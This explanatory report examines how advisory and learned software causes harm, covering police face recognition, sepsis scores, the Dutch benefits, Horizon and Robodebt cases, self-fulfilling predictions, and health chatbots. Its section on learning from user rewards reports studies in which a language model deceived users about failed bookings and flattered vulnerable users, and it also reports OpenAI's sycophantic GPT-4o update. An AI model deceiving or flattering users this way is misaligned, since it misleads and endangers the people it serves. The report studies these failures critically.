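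The government's reassurance then rested on people. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of cognitec facevacs dbscan id v55* describes the police as confident that training and established practice protect the public from the bias. The inspectors' findings weaken that argument considerably. In the Home Office's own survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not remember any face-recognition training in the past year. (Only 13 per cent of eligible users took part, so the others may be better or worse.)

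The audits meant to catch mistakes were also inadequate. Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their search records. Two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent in no return or an incomplete one. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports that Greater Manchester Police ran 5,290 searches of the national database in 2023–24. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later audited the force and found that it had no policy for using that database, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

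HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. There were too few records for this finding to count as evidence either way. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such surveillance, names Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and mentions a roofer from north-west London who ended up in court.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

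Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside his school near Baltimore in October 2025 with an empty crisp packet when software monitoring the school's cameras flagged a possible gun. The school district's security team looked at the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for help. Police arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

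Omnilert, the company behind the software, maintained that the process had worked as intended, since the product is designed to get a suspicious image in front of a person quickly. That is a fair description of the first step, where the security team rejected the wrong output. But the rejection did not reach everyone who had received the alert, and the boy had guns pointed at him even though the security team's acceptance rate for wrong advice in this case was zero.

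Allen was not shot, and he was detained for only minutes, so whether this counts as serious harm depends on how one weighs his fear. The incident was clearly dangerous, because armed officers believed a boy was carrying a gun.

### Sepsis scores

Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sold hospitals a score much like the one on the imaginary ward. The score estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues compared the scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays.

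Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's software gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the software would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays, only 12 per cent of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of those who had it.

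The study doesn't show that those 1,709 people were harmed, because doctors were finding most cases by themselves. Of the roughly 840 patients with sepsis whom the software did flag, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, so the score added little to what the staff knew. To show injury, the study would have needed to compare patients whose staff relied on a low score with similar patients whose staff had no score.

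Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals are meant to do before using the product. In 2022 it revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. The older version used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors who already suspected an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Michigan records from about the same years as the first study. The score ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time over the whole stay, but only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for suspected sepsis. These results are for the old model and don't settle how well the revised one works.

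Even a weak score can be useful in some settings. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, where doctors and pharmacists received alerts based on Epic's model for about half of 598 patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the following month. The result may not carry over to a ward where one busy nurse glances at a screen, because emergency departments see patients before anyone has examined them, and in this trial a pharmacist was also watching for alerts.

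In other well-known medical cases, including the health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, the fault is also documented but no specific injury has been identified. Injuries may well have gone unrecognised, because when a patient dies of sepsis after a low score, the records look like those of any other sepsis death.

### False debts, with and without learning

Public administration provides harm on a larger scale, and a useful comparison, because two of its worst cases involved software that learned nothing.

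From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of why the scores were high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

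An official who suspected an application could stop the payments and demand evidence. The repayment demands that followed ruined families. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. For example, if a parent had received €7,000 and could not document a payment of €100, the authority might demand all €7,000 back. Tens of thousands of parents suffered from the affair, many went deeply into debt, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

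It is uncertain how many of these parents the model selected. Some of the worst cases came from investigations in which officials suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to all its clients, which did not require a score from the model. The effects on families are also uncertain. Authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care. Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones in 2022 and found no sign that the affair had made such removals more likely, though critics disputed the comparison.

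| | Dutch risk model | Post Office Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Netherlands | Britain | Australia |
| Learned from data? | Yes | No | No |
| Output | Risk score for an application | Shortfall in a branch's accounts | Supposed overpayment of benefit |
| Who acted on it | Benefits officials | Investigators, prosecutors and courts | Often no official before the notice went out |
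| Main harm | Wrongful repayment demands and debt | More than 900 convictions | Unlawful claims against more than 400,000 people |

From around 2000, bugs in the accounting program Horizon made it show money missing from post office branches when nothing was missing. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran those branches pay the difference, or prosecuted them. They could not inspect the central records, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. The Post Office also told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble, which hid the other cases that might have exposed a shared fault. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result.

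Robodebt miscalculated debts by taking a person's yearly income from tax records and spreading it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job had an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. This person had truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefit, but the program counted A$1,000 in each of them and calculated an overpayment. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. Officials had largely stopped checking the results before the notices went out, so the program was barely advisory.

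In all three countries, people were held to owe money on the basis of an official figure, which they had to disprove without the records they needed. Software that doesn't learn can cause the same harm. In the Dutch case, the model may explain why one family came under suspicion and its neighbours did not, but the debt was so large because of a rule that people had written and judges had approved. Replacing the model with a fixed list of risk factors would have left that rule in place.

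### Names on a target list

The most serious allegations concern armed forces and are also the hardest to check. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published a report, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, about a system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

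If those figures are right, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that the target was a man would catch cases where a fighter had passed his phone to his wife, but it would miss every civilian man whose name or habits resembled a fighter's. As described, people checked nearly every output, but their check could barely detect the error that mattered, which was marking a civilian as a fighter.

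The Israeli military rejects this account. It denies using AI to identify people as terrorists, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says that analysts must examine each target independently. *The Guardian* also published testimony from the same six officers, so its report adds little confirmation. Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts used it. Neither side has released records that connect a particular death to a particular rating, and the only source for the error rate and the 20 seconds is the officers' testimony.

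American officials have been more open about using such software, though not about its errors. In February 2024, a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that image-recognition software from a programme called Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions. The public has no means of finding out how often those people rejected a wrong suggestion.

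### What case records cannot show

Sixteen wrongful arrests in the United States since 2019 could mean a low error rate or a terrible one, because there is no national total of the searches police ran. In Britain, the number of police searches is roughly known, but there is no reliable count of wrongful arrests. If one search in 100,000 led to a wrongful arrest, 300,000 searches a year would produce three, and if one in 10,000 did, they would produce 30. The couple of cases reported in the press are consistent with either rate.

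Cases also reach the public late and by accident. Kimberlee Williams went to jail in 2021, and the ACLU added her case to its list in 2026. The ACLU says the police did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for the warrant. People who never learn that software was involved cannot complain about it. Those whom the police released after an hour, or who pleaded guilty to get home sooner, are even less likely to find a lawyer who will publicise the case. This suggests that the lists leave out cases, though they may also include people whom the police would have arrested anyway because a detective already suspected them.

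The evidence of benefit is also selective, since the Home Office chose its examples just as the ACLU chose its own. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect took about fourteen days without retrospective search and typically minutes with it. It also describes a man who attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. Police arrested him within 48 hours with the help of a face search, and he later received a life sentence. Faster identification matters because a violent man who is free for another two weeks may hurt someone else. But the study's times measure how quickly police got a name, not whether it was the right one. HMICFRS found that forces generally could not show that the searches had clearly improved performance. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, labels one force's use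 of such searches against theft "untested" in *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025).

Police have reported very few errors from live face recognition, which uses cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans. London's Metropolitan Police claimed one false alert among almost half a million faces in a trial in Croydon, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the force has not released its full evaluation.

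If accurate, these figures mean that each scan carries a tiny risk for an ordinary pedestrian. They don't show how far an officer should trust an alert, because the same number of scans could produce one false alert among 100 alerts or one among two. They also leave out the wanted people whom the cameras missed. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex paused its own deployments after it identified possible problems with accuracy and bias.

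These figures can't be used to work out how many innocent people the police would have arrested without the software. Witnesses also pick the wrong person from line-ups, and neighbours report lookalikes after public appeals. HMICFRS credits face search with reducing the need for such appeals, so the software may have prevented some wrongful arrests as well as causing others. To find out, researchers would have to track what happened to everyone named in a random sample of searches, and to a random sample of suspects whom witnesses named without the software's help. HMICFRS wants police leaders to set rules by the end of 2027 on what forces must record about their searches, which would supply the first half of that comparison.

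## What does learning add to the danger of advisory software?

Horizon and Robodebt ruined people without learning anything from data, but learning changes how errors get into software and how hard they are to find. Robodebt's fault was an averaging rule, and anyone who read it could work out what it would do to a person who had a job for only half the year. The hospital's infection score uses weights fitted to old records instead of a written rule. A doctor could still examine and dispute three weights, but a model with several billion has too many for anyone to read.

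A tester could also have compared Robodebt's debts with benefits law, which fixes what each person owes, but no document gives the right score for the woman in bed 12. Finding out whether she has the infection doesn't show whether her score was right, because a patient whose true risk is 6 per cent will sometimes have it. Testers therefore judge learned software by its average performance over many cases, which can be good even when the results for a few patients are very bad.

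### Errors where the data are thin

The average in question is R_emp(h), the model's mean penalty over the m past patients, which the developers minimised when they fitted the weights. Sorting those patients into groups, with m_g patients in group g, shows how much each group counts:

R_emp(h) = Σ (m_g / m) × R_g(h)

R_g is the average penalty within group g, and a group's effect on the overall average depends on its size. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 10,000 past patients took the woman's blood-pressure drug, and the average penalty was 2.0 for them and 0.30 for everyone else. The overall average is 0.3085, barely different from 0.30. Halving the penalty for the 50 would lower it by 0.005, while cutting everyone else's by 2 per cent would lower it by 0.006. If the formula can't do both, fitting will therefore reduce the majority's penalty. The average doesn't account for who the 50 are or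 how badly an error hurts them. Because it is calculated from past patients, it also wouldn't reflect a tenfold rise next year in the number taking the drug.

Small groups also make the score less certain. If 10 per cent of a group had the infection, the estimate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points with 5,000 patients and 4.2 with 50, but the nurse sees "10%" on the screen in both cases.

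When there are no past patients like the new one, the score depends entirely on the shape of the formula. A severe infection sometimes lowers the body temperature instead of raising it. Suppose the hospital's records contain almost no such patients, and a man arrives with a heart rate of 100 and a temperature of 35 °C. His z is −4 + 1.2 − 2.4 = −5.2, so his p is about 0.5 per cent. Because the formula adds 1.2 to z for every degree above 37, it also subtracts 1.2 for every degree below. He may be sicker than the woman in bed 12, but his score is less than a tenth of hers.

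A common safeguard is the "reject option", in which software declines to predict when a case is close to the cutoff, and a person takes over. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why this fails for rare cases. With plenty of data, a score near the cutoff means that patients with and without the infection had similar readings, so doubt is reasonable. In a region with no data, the distance from the cutoff means very little. The man with the low temperature scores 0.5 per cent, far below the cutoff of 20 per cent, so the software would show his score with no sign of doubt. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend sending every rare combination of readings to a person instead. That would help him but not the woman, because her heart rate of 82 and temperature of 38 °C are common, and the drug that makes them misleading is not among the inputs.

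Varshney and Alemzadeh also recommend models simple enough for people to read, even if they are somewhat less accurate on average. A doctor who saw the hospital's formula would probably object that a temperature of 35 shouldn't count as reassuring. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't think explaining a complex model afterwards gives the same assurance, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the score.

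### Predicting the wrong thing

More data won't help if the recorded outcome isn't what users care about. Developers can only fit a model to what someone recorded, which may be a poor substitute. The best-known example comes from American healthcare.

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The product predicted the cost of a patient's care. American healthcare spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care, so their predicted costs were lower too. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The article cites industry estimates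 that health systems apply this whole class of products to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) explains why the developers chose cost. They wanted to find patients with high future needs, but no dataset has a column for them. Sick people generate costs, so cost seemed a reasonable stand-in.

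An invented example shows why cost failed as a stand-in for need. Two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One has good access and gets 90 per cent of it, and the other has poor access and gets 60 per cent. A perfect predictor of cost would give $9,000 for the first and $6,000 for the second. If the cutoff for extra help is $8,000, only the first patient qualifies. Someone with poor access would have to need $13,333 of care to reach the cutoff, compared with $8,889 for someone with good access. At the same score, the patient with poor access is therefore sicker, and predicting cost more accurately would not reduce this gap.

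New York's financial and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, at about the time the study came out. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, they asked the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. There was already evidence that a repair was possible. In one example, the researchers looked at more than future cost and reduced the bias by 84 per cent, as Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports. But Obermeyer told the Senate more than four years later that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He wants public health programmes to refuse to pay for a cost predictor that its maker sells as a measure of "health needs". (He also co-founded a company that tests such algorithms, though it offers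 the testing free.)

A programmer could make the same mistake by writing a rule that ranks patients by spending, but anyone reading that rule would see the word "spending". In the learned product, spending appeared only in the training set-up, while the people who used it saw a risk score.

The invented hospital may have a similar problem. Suppose it records an infection only when a laboratory confirms one. Untested patients then count as uninfected, and staff are less likely to test a patient with a low score. If the woman in bed 12 had died without being tested, her score of 6 per cent would have counted as a good prediction in the records.

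### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Suppose software marks 100 patients as hopeless. While doctors still treat everybody, 70 of them die and 30 survive, so the mark is right 70 per cent of the time. The hospital then withholds treatment from marked patients, and all 100 die, including the 30 whom treatment would have saved. The hospital's performance report now shows that the mark's accuracy has improved to 100 per cent.

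*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. For the 30 patients, the mark changed the outcome. The other 70 would have died even with treatment, but because of the mark they died untreated. The hospital's records look the same for both groups, so nobody can use them to tell which patients treatment would have saved.

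The problem can arise even when the measure of success is sensible and the hospital is careful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of needless radiotherapy. The centre treats only the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the wrong patients. Those with fast-growing tumours die sooner than before, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model ranks patients by survival even more accurately than before.

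Better ranking after a model comes into use can therefore mean opposite things. It depends on what the doctors did before and what they do now:

| Before the model | With the model | Ranking afterwards | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only those with a good outlook | Better | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat only those with a good outlook | Worse | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Treat only those at high risk | Better | Harmful |
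| Treat no one | Treat only those at high risk | Worse | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved this for a deliberately simple case with two kinds of patient and one treatment, which either everyone or no one received before the model was deployed. They then ran simulations with moderate treatment effects and still found harmful models that ranked patients well. These results show that a model can rank patients well and still cause harm, but not how many hospitals use such a model. They also mean that a poor ranking after deployment, like the one Michigan's researchers found for Epic's sepsis score, has more than one possible explanation.

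Calibration, the match between scores and actual rates, is no better as a sign of safety. If a score leads doctors to change a treatment, and the change affects how often the outcome occurs, the old score no longer fits. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes, so a useful model has to lose its calibration.

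Doctors' forecasts can also fulfil themselves, but learning adds a further danger, because developers may train the next version of the software on records that the last version distorted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary patient with failing lungs after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance. For the next five years, similar transplant patients get no ECMO and die. The developers retrain the model on those years, and it now predicts a 0 per cent chance. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save such patients, but the hospital has no way of noticing.

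Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write this kind of retraining as a rule:

θ_(t+1) = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

The weights now in use are θ_t, and ℓ is the penalty. Each case Z consists of readings and their outcome, and D(θ_t) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on the advice those weights produce. The developers then choose the next weights, θ_(t+1), that would have done best on the cases the current weights helped produce.

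Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Numbers based on their simplest mathematical example, a biased coin, illustrate the effect. Suppose that on equal terms one group of borrowers would repay 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. For each point that the bank's prediction is above or below 50, a group's actual repayment rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point from its equal-terms level. The bank predicts 70 and 30, sets its interest rates accordingly, and observes repayment rates of 74 and 26. It retrains, predicts 74 and 26, and observes 74.8 and 25.2. With further retraining, predictions and outcomes both settle at 75 and 25. The model is then accurate, but five more borrowers in every hundred from the weaker group default than would have on equal terms.

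Minimizing the error would make things worse for them. In this example, the model with the smallest squared error predicts repayment rates of about 83% and 17%, which pushes the actual rates to about 77% and 23%. Lopsided outcomes are easier to predict, so a model can reduce its error by making outcomes more lopsided.

Retraining doesn't always settle, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the penalty function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough everywhere, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the cases. Under related conditions, the settled model is also close to the one with the lowest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where the two models are arbitrarily far apart. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can match the outcomes it causes and still have the highest error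 of any available predictor. Neither stability nor error measures how the borrowers fare.

Feedback can also make a good model worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe software that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Staff give patients fluids early, their blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose 40 in 100 patients with certain readings would go into shock untreated, and early treatment cuts that to 10. A model retrained on those records puts such patients' risk at 10 per cent, below the hospital's threshold for red. If staff then stop treating them early, the rate of shock returns to 40 in 100.

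*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Another remedy is to predict each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. For the 100 marked patients, that would show a 30 per cent chance with treatment and no chance without it. Both remedies need records of similar patients whom doctors treated differently, and a hospital that withholds treatment from every marked patient stops producing those records.

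### Learning what users reward

Some developers train a model directly on how people react to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that training can produce answers chosen for their effect on the reader. The earlier argument about very capable question-answering systems depends on this possibility.

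The researchers began with a small language model whose makers had already trained it to be safe, and which behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to give answers more like the well-rated ones, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking failed out of the user's sight, it reported success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It also left out the drawbacks when users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking.

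In those runs, every user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then reduced the share to 2 per cent in the therapy conversations, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and treated the rest properly. The reason is visible in the average that training maximises:

average approval = 0.98 × approval from ordinary users + 0.02 × approval from vulnerable users

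If a conversation reveals which kind of user is present, a model can raise both terms at once by giving good answers to the first kind and flattering the second. Such a model is hard to detect. A reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between it and the original model.

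The repairs had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. When a second language model removed bad conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped giving users false information about bookings but began steering them away from booking.

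Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad answers, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it does not measure how many people such training has hurt. They do cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on the judgements of real evaluators made a model better at misleading them about facts and computer code.

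On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that caused a milder form of the problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

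OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction. That reaction was poor evidence, because the company had also used ratings from users to train the update.

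OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI put its audience at 500 million people a week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the subject. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's written goals for its models.

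This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and a hacker quoted in Fortune put at least some of the blame on the standing instructions. OpenAI gives no count of people harmed in those few days. The episode is still good evidence that a developer with ample resources, a written rule against flattery and several layers of testing can release a model that flatters users.

### Software that changes after approval

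GPT-4o and a hospital's infection score need different kinds of attention because they change at different rates. GPT-4o's April update was one of five major ones in about a year, while a hospital might use the same infection score for a decade.

A frozen model always gives the same score for the same readings, so people can learn to expect its mistakes. But if doctors start prescribing the woman's blood-pressure drug to ten times as many patients, the software will miss more infections even though nobody has changed it. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that no fixed model can keep improving care as patients and medical practice change.

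Each update fixes some of these problems and may introduce others. Suppose the old version of the score is wrong for 50 patients in 1,000 and the new version for only 40, but the old version was right about 25 of those 40. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but a nurse who has learned to double-check patients on the blood-pressure drug now faces 25 errors in cases where the software used to be reliable.

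A model that keeps learning from each day's cases has no versions to compare, and it will have changed since any approval it received. Balcarcel and colleagues note that regulators have traditionally assumed a fixed product, and that there is little evidence on how to update such models well. The FDA, the American regulator, lets manufacturers include some future updates and a monitoring plan in their first application. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues object that this monitoring seems to centre on predictive performance, which improved in the case of the 100 hopeless patients.

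A chatbot with fixed weights can still give someone different advice in June than in January, because it has stored more about them. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse.

### What learning makes easier to correct

Learned software is also easier to test than the people it advises, because anyone with access can run it again. A hospital can rerun its score on 100,000 old records, changing only the patients' recorded sex or age, and see which scores change, which it can't do with a nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the cost predictor's bias so precisely because every patient had a recorded score, whereas doctors who quietly favour some patients leave no such record.

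Biased software may also replace human decisions that are more biased. A 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database describes tests in which machine-learning systems were biased, but less so than people. Ghani, one of the researchers, complained that society still relies on humans for important decisions.

A correction can also spread quickly. OpenAI replaced a faulty model for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, and no training course could change the habits of that many doctors so fast. But users had noticed the model's flattery, and journalists were already asking about it. If a model misled only 2 per cent of its users, or missed infections only in patients on one drug, most people would have nothing to complain about. Someone would have to look for the error, with the right records and permission to use them. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, but outsiders rarely do because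 most such products are proprietary.

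## What changes when the software advises the public directly?

A nurse who gets a wrong score can still look at the patient, ask a colleague or call a doctor. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has to do several people's jobs alone, choosing which symptoms to mention, judging whether the answer makes sense and acting on it. Most people have no training for this, and no colleague reviews the case afterwards. If the advice is wrong, it usually injures the same person who had to check it.

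People who ask a chatbot about their health can get an answer when no surgery is open. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. In a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or a condition, and questions about symptoms became more common in the evening and at night.

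Many people who ask a chatbot for medical advice would otherwise search the web, guess or wait until morning. A chatbot could be much worse than a doctor and still be better than those alternatives.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot's help

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group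 used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios without a participant involved, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

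The conversations show where the models' knowledge went missing:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 91 to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 66 to 73% |
| Participant's own answer afterwards | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. A doctor would have asked about a stiff neck, but a person who doesn't know that it matters has no reason to mention it.

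More of the loss came afterwards, when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did little better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent, which made choosing harder. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

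More than half of the participants in the trial chose the wrong level of care, whether they used a chatbot or a web search, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The trial doesn't show that chatbots led people to worse decisions about care than a web search would have, but it does undermine the assumption that the public will get the right answer from a model that can produce it. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, and their results in each scenario had no measurable relationship to those of the real participants using the same model.

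All the conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are old. The participants were not ill or frightened, and nothing happened to them if they chose badly. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, but that doesn't show that they draw out symptoms a patient fails to mention. Hua and colleagues tested something close to this in August 2026.

The benchmark CARE-Bench reveals a patient's story in stages and compares a model's advice at each stage with the action that the facts so far support. It tested 11 models on 269 such stages. At some stages, the right response was to ask for more information before recommending anything. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models did this only 33.5 per cent of the time. In one example, a user wrote only that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT advised them to sit down, listed more than a dozen signs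 that would justify an emergency call, went through common causes, and asked questions only at the end.

Hua and colleagues count this as a failure because a dizzy person will struggle to find the next step in it. They seem right about the layout, but someone having a stroke needs the emergency warning more than a well-chosen question. The benchmark also relies heavily on one model, GPT-5.5, which drafted the cases and classified the answers. The human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and, for the harder cases, a medical trainee.

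### Judging how urgent a problem is

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used written cases to test its triage, meaning how it judged the urgency of a patient's need for care. In 51.6 per cent of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to an emergency department.

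That percentage represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two medical situations, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers wrote each situation with and without test results and varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. So it seems to recognise textbook emergencies but miss some whose danger lies in how they will develop. One asthma response noted an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

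The test also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four lettered options and told it not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency cases to six other models. The models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time in the original format, 21 per cent when they got a natural-sounding message but had to reply with a letter, and 50 per cent when they could answer in ordinary prose. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, though, three models did far better in prose than with letters. The format clearly affects the results, but not in a consistent direction.

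All the prose errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring put in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital at once if some further sign appeared. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think a chatbot should work this way, since the patient can reply. But conditional advice leaves the triage to the patient, who has to decide whether they are "struggling to breathe" or merely wheezing. Bean's participants were poor at that kind of judgement. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to ChatGPT Health in their region, so their results are little help in judging whether it has improved.

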